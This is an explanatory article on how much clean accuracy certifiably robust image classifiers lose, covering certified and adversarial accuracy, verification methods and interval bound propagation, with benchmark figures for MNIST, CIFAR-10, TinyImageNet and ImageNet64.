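# How much clean accuracy certifiably robust image classifiers give up: the measured record since 2018

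## What do clean and certified accuracy measure, and how is the cost computed?

A certifiably robust image classifier is a neural network whose prediction on a given image comes with a proof that no change to the image below a stated size can make the network choose another class. Interest in such proofs grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, which are images with pixel values deliberately shifted so slightly that a person sees no difference but an ordinary network gets them wrong. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts how many early defences held up against the attacks of their day and then failed against stronger ones. For the images and perturbation sizes it covers, a proof holds against every attack, including those not yet invented.

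Networks whose robustness can be proved classify unaltered images less accurately than networks that don't have to allow such a proof. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, still calls this loss of accuracy significant. Its measured size depends on which perturbations the proof covers and which network is used for comparison.

### Perturbations and their size

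An image enters the network as a list of d numbers from 0 to 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A perturbation δ is a second list of d numbers added to the first. It is adversarial if the network then predicts a wrong class. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, assume the strongest opponent, who knows the network's architecture and every parameter and may pick any perturbed image within a distance ε, called the radius, of the original.

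Distance requires a norm, and two of them matter here. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the standard definitions:

- ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single input;
- ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), the ordinary Euclidean length.

An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows every pixel value to change at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps of an 8-bit image. An ℓ2 radius limits the combined size of the changes, so a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others. For a grayscale image with only two pixels, the allowed region would be a square under ℓ∞ and a disc under ℓ2.

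### Clean, adversarial and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Many authors call it "standard" or "natural" accuracy. Adversarial accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a specific attack has searched for a harmful perturbation within the radius. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the radius changes the prediction. The definition requires correctness because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, and Brau and colleagues point out that a confidently wrong prediction can have a valid certificate.

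The last two figures estimate true robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, whether or not anyone can prove it. Researchers can rarely compute this share. At radius 0, it equals clean accuracy.

The order of these numbers follows from comparing sets of images. Every certified image is truly robust, while some truly robust images lack a proof because the method was too weak or ran out of time. Every truly robust image survives every attack, while some fragile images survive a given attack because it missed the harmful perturbation. And since "no change at all" lies within any radius, a truly robust image must also be correct when nobody has touched it. Hence:

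certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy

true robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

A network's true robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its adversarial accuracy. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of training methods for certifiable networks, reports a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 78.82% and, at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, a certified accuracy of 64.41% and an adversarial accuracy of 67.69%. Its true robust accuracy at that radius therefore lies between 64.41% and 67.69%, a range of 3.28 points.

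The band can also be nearly useless. For adversarially trained networks (those trained on perturbed images that an attack finds), Mao and colleagues put certified accuracy at about zero because their verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are a small sample, and even if the estimate is accurate, it reflects how hard these networks are to verify, since most of their correct predictions at the smaller radii survived strong attacks.

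### How a proof for one image works

The network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. For an image of true class y, the margin over another class j is the score of y minus the score of j. Certifying the image means showing that the smallest value of this margin within the radius is above zero for every other class, so the prediction cannot change there.

Finding the exact minimum margin is NP-complete for ReLU networks, the common kind whose neurons output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. An incomplete verifier instead encloses everything the network could output in a simpler, larger set and finds the smallest margin in that set. Interval bound propagation, the version that needs the least computation, keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Because the larger set includes outputs that the real network cannot produce, the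 computed margin never exceeds the true minimum. In an invented example where the true minimum is 0.4, a fairly tight method might return 0.1 and certify the image, while a looser one might return −0.2 and fail to certify it. The negative result is not evidence that an adversarial example exists.

Given enough time, a complete verifier can determine whether any allowed perturbation changes the predicted class, usually by branch and bound. The program first quickly computes a bound for the whole problem and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise it splits the problem, typically by picking a neuron whose input might be negative or positive and treating the two cases separately. The neuron is linear within each case, so the bound tightens. The program discards every case with a positive bound and keeps splitting the rest until no cases remain, which proves that the image is robust, or until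 it finds a perturbation that changes the class. The number of cases can double with each split, so the worst-case running time is exponential in the size of the network. Researchers therefore set a time limit per image and count the image as uncertified when it expires. This matters when comparing papers, because a faster verifier or a longer limit can raise a network's certified accuracy without changing the network or its clean accuracy.

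The third route needs no search. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, in stated norms. If a network's designers know L for the ℓ2 norm, a perturbation of length r moves the vector of scores by at most L·r. The margin shrinks fastest when the leading score falls and a rival's rises by the same amount, which costs at most √2·L·r. So the prediction holds for every perturbation shorter than

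margin / (√2·L),

where the margin is the lead over the closest rival on the unperturbed image. Brau and colleagues stress how cheap this is: one ordinary pass through the network yields the certificate. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.3, the certified radius is about 0.21, enough for a radius of 36/255 (0.14) but too little for 72/255 (0.28). The ℓ∞ version differs only in the constant. In a network that is 1-Lipschitz in that norm, each score moves by at most r, so the certified radius is half the margin, the rule that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, apply. The difficulty lies in building networks with a small known L that still classify well.

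All three routes are deterministic, so a certified image is robust, barring software or rounding errors. Randomized smoothing gives a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, though its results can also be reported as "certified accuracy". It classifies many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and takes the majority vote. A clearer majority gives a larger certified radius. Because the program estimates the vote shares from a finite sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) plots certificates computed with 100,000 noise samples and a confidence parameter of 0.001. The certificate applies to the voting procedure, which requires many passes per image, and not to the underlying network on its own.

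### The datasets and their standard radii

Four image collections carry most of the record.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Inputs (d) | Classes | Evaluation images | Standard ℓ∞ radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 28×28 | 784 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 32×32 | 3,072 | 10 | 10,000 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| TinyImageNet | colour photographs | 64×64 | 12,288 | 200 | 10,000 | 1/255 |
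| ImageNet64 | colour photographs | 64×64 | 12,288 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1/255 |

*ASP* (2023), a paper on choosing small substitute datasets, gives the counts for CIFAR-10 and full ImageNet. ImageNet64 has the same counts as ImageNet because *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) kept all the classes and images and reduced only the resolution. Accuracy on TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 is measured on their public validation sets. On a set of 10,000 images, a tenth of a percentage point is ten images, and an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about half a point, so differences in the second decimal place deserve little weight.

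The ℓ∞ radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10 go back at least to Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, who reported results at all four. The same paper introduced 36/255 as an ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10; later work added its double and triple, 72/255 and 108/255. Wong and colleagues chose it so that the ℓ2 ball would have roughly the volume of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, using the conversion

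ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞.

The standard ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is smaller than its stated rationale implies. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, the formula gives about 62.5/255. It gives 36/255 only for d = 1,024, the number of pixels in the image, which suggests that the calculation left out the three colour channels.

### Why ℓ∞ and ℓ2 scores do not share a ranking

If each of an image's d input values changes by the full ℓ∞ radius ε, the perturbed image sits at a corner of the allowed cube, at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from the original. For CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255, that distance is about 1.74, roughly twelve times the ℓ2 radius 36/255 (about 0.14). Even the ℓ2 radius 108/255 (about 0.42) is slightly less than the distance to a corner of the smaller ℓ∞ cube of radius 2/255 (about 0.43).

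An ℓ2 budget of 36/255 lets an attacker shift only 20 of the 3,072 inputs by 8 steps each, or all of them by about 0.65 of a step. But it also allows a single input to change by 36 steps, which the ℓ∞ limit of 8 forbids, so neither set of perturbations contains the other. A network with 60% certified accuracy at ℓ2 36/255 is therefore not necessarily more robust than one with 35% at ℓ∞ 8/255.

A certificate in one norm implies one in the other, but the conversion is inefficient. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) describes it for randomized smoothing, which works mainly in ℓ2. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius ε this way requires certifying an ℓ2 radius ε√d, where d is the input dimension. The converted scores are competitive on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, but the method fails at larger radii, where the required ℓ2 ball becomes very large.

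Although the ℓ∞ threats are large by this measure, they do not make the images ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues quote measurements showing that differently labelled images in CIFAR-10 lie more than 2 × 0.106 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, while the standard radius is 8/255, or 0.031. In MNIST they lie more than 2 × 0.369 apart, and the standard radius is 0.3. Balls of the standard radius around two such images never overlap, so some classifier could be both fully accurate and fully robust on them. Zhang and colleagues construct one, a two-layer network of an unusual type with 100% certified accuracy on any dataset separated in this way. This construction shows that overlap between the classes does not force the loss of accuracy at these radii. However, the network works by storing every image and looking up the nearest, so the result offers no assurance about images outside the stored set.

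### The gap and the share closed

The clean-accuracy gap is a subtraction:

gap = clean accuracy of a named baseline − clean accuracy of the certified model,

in percentage points. The baseline may be an undefended network, trained for clean accuracy alone, or an adversarially trained one. To follow a benchmark over time, divide the reduction in the gap by the gap at the first certified result:

share of the gap closed = (first gap − latest gap) / first gap.

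In an invented example, the baseline reaches 90% clean accuracy, the first certified model 70% and the latest 80%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 10, so half of it has closed. With a stronger baseline at 95%, the same two models leave gaps of 25 and 15 points, and the share of the gap closed falls to 40%. This share therefore means little unless the baseline is named and is the same for the first and latest results. The share also doesn't show how large the gain was. On a benchmark where the first gap was 2 points, a gain of 1 point closes half of it.

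Both formulas contain only clean accuracy, so a model can score well on them without being certifiably robust. An undefended network closes the whole gap by definition, yet certifies almost nothing. Anyone training certified models can make the same trade to a lesser degree. De Palma describes a family of training losses with a parameter, α, that runs from pure adversarial training at 0 to training purely on computed bounds at 1. Lowering α tends to raise clean accuracy but make robustness harder to prove. If the latest model in the example had reached its 80% clean accuracy while certified accuracy dropped from 50% to 35%, it would have moved along an existing trade-off without improving it.

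Certified accuracy can also rise while clean accuracy falls. Wong and colleagues trained cascades, sequences of networks in which each handles the images that its predecessors could not certify. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a cascade of residual networks raised certified accuracy from 53.89% to 63.59% and lowered clean accuracy from 68.28% to 64.07%. Reporting only the gain of almost ten points or only the loss of about four would leave out half of the result. Similarly, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than a rival method in a common set-up, but that figure alone does not show the effect on clean accuracy.

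A rise in clean accuracy counts as progress only if certified accuracy does not fall for the same dataset, norm and radius. When one model has higher clean accuracy and another has higher certified accuracy, the choice between them depends on how much clean accuracy a user would give up for a proof of robustness.

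## Which ordinary networks should a certified one be compared with?

The clean-accuracy gap depends as much on the baseline as on the certified network. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, the certified network with the highest clean accuracy in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues classifies 54.28% of unperturbed images correctly. An undefended network of the same architecture scores 36.99 points higher, and an adversarially trained one scores 24.67 points higher. The gap is 40.50 points for a much larger undefended network and 39.40 points for a much larger adversarially trained one.

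The best comparison depends on what one wants to know. Comparing a certified network with an undefended one that has the same layers shows how much accuracy the design loses when it is trained to make proofs possible. An adversarially trained network with the same layers already resists attacks, so the gap between it and the certified network is roughly the accuracy given up for the proof alone. Someone choosing a classifier for actual use would compare it with the larger networks, since people who don't need a certificate have no reason to use a small network.

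Comparing a certified network with a larger ordinary one mixes the effect of certification with the effect of size. But certified networks are small partly because larger ones can take far longer to verify, and the branch-and-bound program that De Palma used did not support PreActResNet18, a common residual network. Some of the accuracy lost to small size is therefore also a result of needing proofs. Comparing networks with the same architecture is the better way to judge a training method, while a comparison with the best ordinary networks better shows whether certified classifiers could replace them.

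### CNN7 without certificates

Most ℓ∞ results in the certified-training literature come from CNN7, a network of seven convolutional and linear layers. The version that Mao and colleagues use has over 10 million parameters. Trained for clean accuracy alone, without pretraining or extra data, it reaches 99.50% on MNIST, 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet.

The benchmark also includes two forms of adversarial training. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the radius, repeatedly moves the image in the direction that most increases the network's error, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the radius. The network then trains on the resulting image. EDAC, a more recent method, adds another gradient step meant to help the robustness carry over to unseen images.

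On MNIST, adversarial training barely changes CNN7's clean accuracy. The EDAC networks reach 99.58% at radius 0.1 and 99.51% at 0.3, compared with 99.50% for the undefended network. The larger lead, eight images in 10,000, is no evidence that adversarial training helps, but it makes a large loss implausible. On CIFAR-10, EDAC's loss grows from 2.09 points at radius 2/255 to 12.32 at 8/255.

These figures allow a rough division of the certified network's loss of clean accuracy into two parts. At 8/255, clean accuracy falls from 91.27% to 78.95% with adversarial training and to 54.28% with certified training, so about a third of the loss comes with robustness against attacks and two thirds with provability. At 2/255, it falls from 91.27% to 89.18% and then to 78.82%, so provability accounts for about five sixths. The division is approximate because the networks do not offer equal protection.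 At 2/255, the certified network withstands attacks on only 67.69% of images, compared with 72.42% for the EDAC network.

De Palma provides a second set of adversarially trained CNN7s. They served as teachers, and certified networks learned to imitate their internal features. The teachers' clean accuracy is 88.23% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 78.16% at 8/255, 47.18% on TinyImageNet and 40.30% on ImageNet64. De Palma picked each teacher for the quality of the certified network it produced, so these may not be the most accurate adversarially trained CNN7s. The EDAC network at 2/255 is almost a point more accurate.

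The two papers report very similar clean accuracy but different adversarial accuracy at 8/255. Mao and colleagues measure 35.93% for their PGD network, while De Palma measures 41.62% for a teacher also trained on PGD attacks. Both used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. De Palma trained the teacher for 30 passes through the data, whereas Mao and colleagues used a 240-pass schedule and a different optimiser. Either difference might explain the gap in adversarial accuracy.

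In their benchmark, Mao and colleagues observe that certified training can beat PGD training even on adversarial accuracy when the radius is large. Their CIFAR-10 example is 36.11% for certified training against 35.93% for PGD. The advantage disappears when certified training is compared with De Palma's teacher or with the EDAC network, which reaches 42.48%. PGD's low score at this radius looks more like the result of a weak baseline than of a limit on adversarial training.

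### Larger networks on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, lowered where someone has found a stronger attack. As of April 2026, the top network on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% adversarial accuracy. That adversarial accuracy is higher than the 72.42% that CNN7 reaches with EDAC at 2/255, a quarter of the radius.

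The leading model is a WideResNet-94-16, a residual network with 94 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the standard design. It has roughly ten times as many weights as the WideResNet-28-10 that the leaderboard lists as its undefended reference. It was also trained on 300 million synthetic images, or 6,000 for every real image in the CIFAR-10 training set. The leaderboard's "extra data" column excludes synthetic images, so the model is listed as using none.

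| Network | Radius | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, undefended | none | none | 94.78% | 0.0% at ℓ∞ 8/255 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ResNet-152 combined with WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 50 million synthetic, plus other extra data | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | none listed | 86.10% | 58.09% |
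| WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | ℓ2 0.5 | extra data | 94.74% | 80.53% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | ℓ2 0.5 | none | 90.90% | 74.50% |

The undefended network in the table, with 94.78% clean accuracy, is a convenient reference but not the best that undefended training can do on CIFAR-10. The combined network has higher clean accuracy, at 95.23%, and also resists attacks on two thirds of the images. Gaps measured from 94.78% are therefore minimum estimates of the gap to the best undefended classifier.

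For the same reason, the leader's 1.10-point gap to the reference understates how much clean accuracy adversarial training gives up. The leader is far larger than the reference and was trained on far more images, and an undefended network of the same size trained on as many images would probably exceed 94.78%. Among entries that list neither extra nor synthetic images, the highest-ranked has a clean accuracy of 86.10%, 8.68 points below the reference.

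Extra data alone makes a large difference. Two WideResNet-70-16 entries from the same 2020 paper differ in whether they used additional images. The one that did has 91.10% clean accuracy and 65.87% adversarial accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255, compared with 85.29% and 57.14% for the one that didn't. A certified network trained on 50,000 images is therefore at a disadvantage when compared with the top entries on this leaderboard.

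The adversarially trained baseline has also improved. The leaderboard's entry for the 2018 paper that established PGD training, a WideResNet-34-10, has 87.14% clean and 44.04% adversarial accuracy. By late 2020, the top entry had 91.10% and 65.87%. The gap between certified networks and the best adversarially trained network of the same year could therefore widen even while certified networks improved.

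Adversarial accuracies can fall after publication if someone finds a better attack, but certified accuracies cannot unless the proof contains an error. The second-place network on RobustBench scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, enough for first place, until an attack adapted to its design cut that to 73.10%. An adapted attack also cut a much weaker entry from 18.50% to 7.40%. The leader's 73.71% could also fall this way.

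One certified network appears on the ℓ∞ leaderboard, in 92nd place out of 99. It is a five-layer convolutional network from 2020 with a clean accuracy of 44.73%, an adversarial accuracy of 32.64% and a certified accuracy of 32.24%. Its true robust accuracy is therefore known to within 0.40 points, more precisely than that of any higher-ranked entry, but its clean accuracy is less than half the leader's.

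The standard leaderboard radius for ℓ2 is 0.5 (127.5/255), which is larger than the three radii common in certified work (36/255, 72/255 and 108/255). In late 2020, RobustBench's front page, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed a WideResNet-70-16 with 94.74% clean accuracy in first place. Adversarially trained networks have since passed 95% at this radius, so the older figure is a slightly lenient baseline for certified networks. The larger radius makes it more lenient still, because a network trained only for 36/255 would probably give up less clean accuracy.

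No leaderboard entry covers ℓ∞ 2/255, but the leader at 8/255 can be used instead, because every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%, so a network can have at least this much clean accuracy and substantial measured robustness at 2/255. A network trained for the smaller radius might do better.

### Why CNN7 flatters certified training on TinyImageNet

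An undefended CNN7 classifies 91.27% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but less than 48% of TinyImageNet images. TinyImageNet is harder, with 200 classes and only 500 training images for each, but the network is also poorly matched to it. To save computation, Mao and colleagues doubled the stride of the last convolution for this dataset, so the layer samples its input more coarsely.

An experiment by De Palma shows that the CNN7 architecture limits accuracy. Adversarial training of a PreActResNet18 on TinyImageNet gave 50.90% clean accuracy after 30 passes through the data, while the CNN7 teacher reached 47.18% after 100. The PreActResNet18 was also 2.94 points more accurate than the undefended CNN7, which reached 47.96%, even though it was trained to withstand attacks. The best undefended network for this dataset must therefore exceed 47.96%, probably by a wide margin.

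A weak baseline has less accuracy to lose, so similar gaps in points can be different proportional losses. The most accurate certified network that Mao and colleagues trained on TinyImageNet has 35.97% clean accuracy, 11.99 points below the undefended CNN7. The corresponding gap on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is similar, at 12.45 points, but the certified network loses a quarter of the baseline's accuracy on TinyImageNet and less than a seventh on CIFAR-10. The TinyImageNet gap grows to 14.93 points if the baseline is the PreActResNet18 instead.

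The same caution applies to any figure for how much of the clean accuracy gap has been closed. A certified CNN7 that matched the accuracy of an undefended CNN7 on TinyImageNet would have closed the whole gap but would still misclassify more than half of the images.

Mao and colleagues did not train on ImageNet64, and the available same-architecture baseline is De Palma's adversarially trained teacher, a CNN7 with a wider penultimate layer and 40.30% clean accuracy. A gap measured from this baseline leaves out any accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. The baseline's accuracy is also limited by using a small network on a task with 1,000 classes, so the gap is best read as a lower limit on the loss.

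### How much of an adversarially trained network can a verifier certify?

If a verifier could certify adversarially trained networks as they are, certified training would be unnecessary and its loss of clean accuracy avoidable. Attempts to do this have mostly failed, though there is less evidence than the usual figure of "about 0" certified accuracy suggests.

That figure in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues rests on only ten images. If ten randomly sampled images all failed, the share of certifiable images could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The sample is small because verification can take so long. If all 10,000 images ran to the limit of 1,000 seconds, verifying one network would take 116 days.

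De Palma checked each teacher on the first 500 images, with up to 600 seconds per image. The table compares these results with those of the certified students on the same images.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Teacher's adversarial accuracy | Teacher's certified accuracy, 500 images | Student's certified accuracy, same 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.26% | 1.2% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.62% | 0.0% | 35.8% |
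| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.17% | 17.4% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 25.34% | 0.0% | 5.6% |

On CIFAR-10, these results support "about 0". At 2/255, the verifier certified six of 500 images, although the teacher resists attacks on nearly three quarters of the full test set. On TinyImageNet, however, the verifier certified 87 of 500 (17.4%), more than half as many as for the student. Even if that were the true share, a random sample of ten images would contain no certifiable ones about one time in seven, so the two papers do not contradict each other.

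The first 500 images are not typical of their datasets, so percentages measured on them don't carry over to the full sets. On ImageNet64, the student's certified accuracy is 5.6% on these images and 13.96% on all 50,000, a difference far too large to be chance. On TinyImageNet, its accuracy is higher on the subset, at 32.6% compared with 27.88% overall. If the teacher's result there shrank in proportion, it would be about 15% on the full set.

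It is unclear why the TinyImageNet teacher is so much easier to verify. The verifier certified none of the ImageNet64 teacher's images at the same small radius of 1/255, so the radius alone cannot explain the difference. Regularisation is a plausible factor, because De Palma's training penalised large weights ten times as heavily on TinyImageNet as on ImageNet64, and smaller weights generally give tighter bounds. But the datasets and training lengths also differed, so the comparison cannot show whether regularisation is the cause.

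Adversarially trained networks are hard to verify in general because they have more unstable neurons than certified networks do. A complete verifier may have to split the problem at each of these neurons. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons by feeding the networks randomly perturbed images. On MNIST at radius 0.1, training with interval bounds left about a third as many as adversarial training with EDAC did.

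### Baselines by dataset and radius

In the table below, each pair gives clean accuracy and then adversarial accuracy, in per cent. A single number is clean accuracy, and a dash means the table sets no baseline. The CNN7 columns are suited to comparing training methods. The columns for larger networks are better suited to judging what a user gives up, although differences in size and data also affect that comparison. Adversarial accuracies come from AutoAttack, except for the PreActResNet18 on TinyImageNet, which was tested with a weaker 40-step PGD attack. The CNN7 teacher scores 36.07% under that attack and 34.17% under AutoAttack.

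| Dataset and radius | CNN7, undefended | CNN7, PGD | CNN7, EDAC | CNN7, De Palma's teacher | Larger network, undefended | Larger network, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.47 / 98.97 | 99.58 / 98.95 | – | – | – |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.43 / 93.83 | 99.51 / 95.02 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 / 72.41 | 89.18 / 72.42 | 88.23 / 73.26 | 94.78 | 93.68 (trained for 8/255) |
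| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.71 / 35.93 | 78.95 / 42.48 | 78.16 / 41.62 | 94.78 | 93.68 / 73.71 |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 / 33.16 | 46.79 / 33.16 | 47.18 / 34.17 | above 50.90 | 50.90 / 39.98 |
| ImageNet64, ℓ∞ 1/255 | – | – | – | 40.30 / 25.34 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | – | – | – | – | 94.78 | 94.74 / 80.53 (late 2020) |

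## Is any accuracy cost left on MNIST?

Certified networks still lose a little clean accuracy on MNIST. The best results Melis and colleagues report for a certified CNN7 are 99.25% at ℓ∞ radius 0.1 and 98.85% at 0.3, compared with 99.50% for an undefended CNN7. Those gaps amount to 25 and 65 of the 10,000 test images. In May 2018 the gap at 0.3 was more than 14 points. Most of it disappeared within five months, after researchers switched to training against a cruder bound on the network's outputs.

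### The convex outer bound

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained a small convolutional network to minimise an upper bound on its worst loss within the radius. The difficulty in computing such a bound comes from neurons whose input ẑ could be negative or positive, lying somewhere between ℓ < 0 and u > 0. The output z = max(0, ẑ) then follows a bent line, and Wong and Kolter replace that line with the triangle around it:

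z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ) / (u − ℓ).

A neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no triangle, and the method treats it exactly.

All these conditions are linear, so finding the smallest margin becomes a linear program. Solving one for every image and every rival class would take too long during training, so Wong and Kolter use the dual problem, in which every permitted solution gives a value no higher than the smallest margin. They compute one such solution with a formula that takes a single backward pass through a slightly modified network. The method also needs ℓ and u for each neuron, and computing these took most of the time. Training on MNIST took about five hours, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

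At radius 0.1, the network reached 98.20% clean and 94.18% certified accuracy. An undefended network with the same layers reached 98.93% clean accuracy, so making the network certifiable lowered clean accuracy by 0.73 points. A concurrent method by Raghunathan and colleagues, limited to two-layer networks, reached only 65% certified accuracy.

Wong and colleagues then made larger networks practical by using random projections to estimate the terms that took the most computation, so that computing time grew linearly with the number of hidden neurons rather than quadratically. At 0.1, a larger network reached 98.92% clean and 96.33% certified accuracy. At 0.3, the single network with the highest certified accuracy reached only 85.13% clean and 56.90% certified accuracy. A cascade of networks raised certified accuracy at 0.3 to 66.36%, but clean accuracy fell to 66.36% as well.

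At the larger radius, the larger network certified 54.34% of images, fewer than the small one. Wong and colleagues attribute this sort of failure to the bound, which acts as a penalty on the weights. In a two-layer network the penalty is proportional to ε, so for the same weights it is three times as large at 0.3 as at 0.1. They found that many filters shrank to exactly zero, which left much of the network unused.

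### Interval bound propagation, step by step

In *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) borrowed a technique from program analysis called abstract interpretation, which runs a program on a whole set of possible inputs at once. Their method, DiffAI, passes a set of images through the network, and a rule for each layer produces a new set that contains every possible output. They offer several rules that trade precision against speed. The simplest uses boxes, which keep a separate range for each neuron. Zonotopes are more precise because they also record some of the ways neurons vary together.

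Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that interval bounds alone could outperform more elaborate bounds. Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with a range from x − ε to x + ε for each pixel value x and passes these ranges through the network.

1. **Linear layer.** Convert each range into a centre μ (half the sum of its ends) and a radius r (half their difference). For a layer with weights W and biases b, the new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values cover the worst case, in which every input moves in whichever direction pushes the neuron furthest.
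2. **ReLU.** Apply the function to both ends of the range. A range from −0.2 to 0.5 becomes 0 to 0.5.
3. **Worst-case scores.** At the output, take the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class. If the true class still has the highest score, the image is certified.
4. **Loss.** Compute the usual cross-entropy loss (CE) on the ordinary scores and on the worst-case scores, then combine the two:

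L = κ · CE(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · CE(worst-case scores).

Training against this loss from the start was unstable, so Gowal and colleagues introduced the bounds gradually. They lowered κ from 1 to 1/2 and raised the training radius from 0 to its target. They also tightened the bounds by merging the last linear layer with the step that subtracts one score from another.

The bounds require about as much computation as two extra passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with the method of Wong and colleagues.

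### A two-neuron example

An invented network shows how the interval bound can cost clean accuracy. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(w·x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(w·x₁ − x₂)

The true class has score h₁ and its rival has score h₂ + 0.3. The radius is 0.1 and the weight w starts at 1.

Image A has x₁ = 0.75 and x₂ = 0.3. The input to h₁ has centre 1.05 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so it ranges from 0.85 to 1.25. The input to h₂ has centre 0.45 and the same radius, so it ranges from 0.25 to 0.65. ReLU changes neither range. The worst-case scores are therefore 0.85 for the true class and 0.95 for the rival. The margin is −0.1, so IBP cannot certify the image.

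Image A is nevertheless robust. Both neurons stay positive throughout the allowed region, so x₁ cancels out of the margin:

(x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.3 = 2x₂ − 0.3.

The margin is always at least 0.1. h₁ falls to 0.85 only when x₁ is 0.65, and h₂ rises to 0.65 only when x₁ is 0.85, so these cannot happen together. Interval arithmetic combines them anyway because it does not track that both neurons depend on the same input. The convex outer bound would certify image A because neither neuron can change sign, so neither needs a triangle.

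Training can certify image A by shrinking w. Near the relevant values of w, the interval bound on the image's margin is 0.1 − 0.2w, which is positive when w is below 0.5. But the network must also classify image B, which is in the same class and has x₁ = x₂ = 0.2. Its ordinary margin is 0.2w − 0.1 for w up to 1, so the network classifies it correctly only if w is above 0.5. With κ = 1/2, the average loss over the two images is lowest at w = 0.4.

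| | w = 1 | w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when unperturbed | A and B | A |
| Truly robust | A | A |
| Certified by intervals | neither | A |
| Average loss | 0.699 | 0.682 |

Training lowered w to prove something about image A that was already true, and the network now misclassifies image B. If the loss had used the exact worst case instead of the interval bound, there would have been no reason to lower w. A real network has millions of other weights, and only experiments can show whether adjusting them would restore the correct answer on image B.

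### How well did IBP work?

On MNIST, Gowal and colleagues' certifiably robust networks lost at most about one point of clean accuracy. Their undefended network reached 99.35%. The robust networks reached 98.94% clean and 97.77% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 0.1, and 98.34% clean and 91.95% certified accuracy at 0.3. The researchers trained with larger perturbations than they tested, 0.2 for the smaller radius and 0.4 for the larger, because this improved robustness on new images.

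Part of the improvement in certified accuracy came from better verification. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with the method of Wong and colleagues and checked it with a complete verifier, with a limit of ten minutes per image. Certified accuracy at 0.3 was 73.08%, compared with the 56.90% originally published. Clean accuracy was still only 86.48%. The training method caused that loss, and IBP removed nearly all of it.

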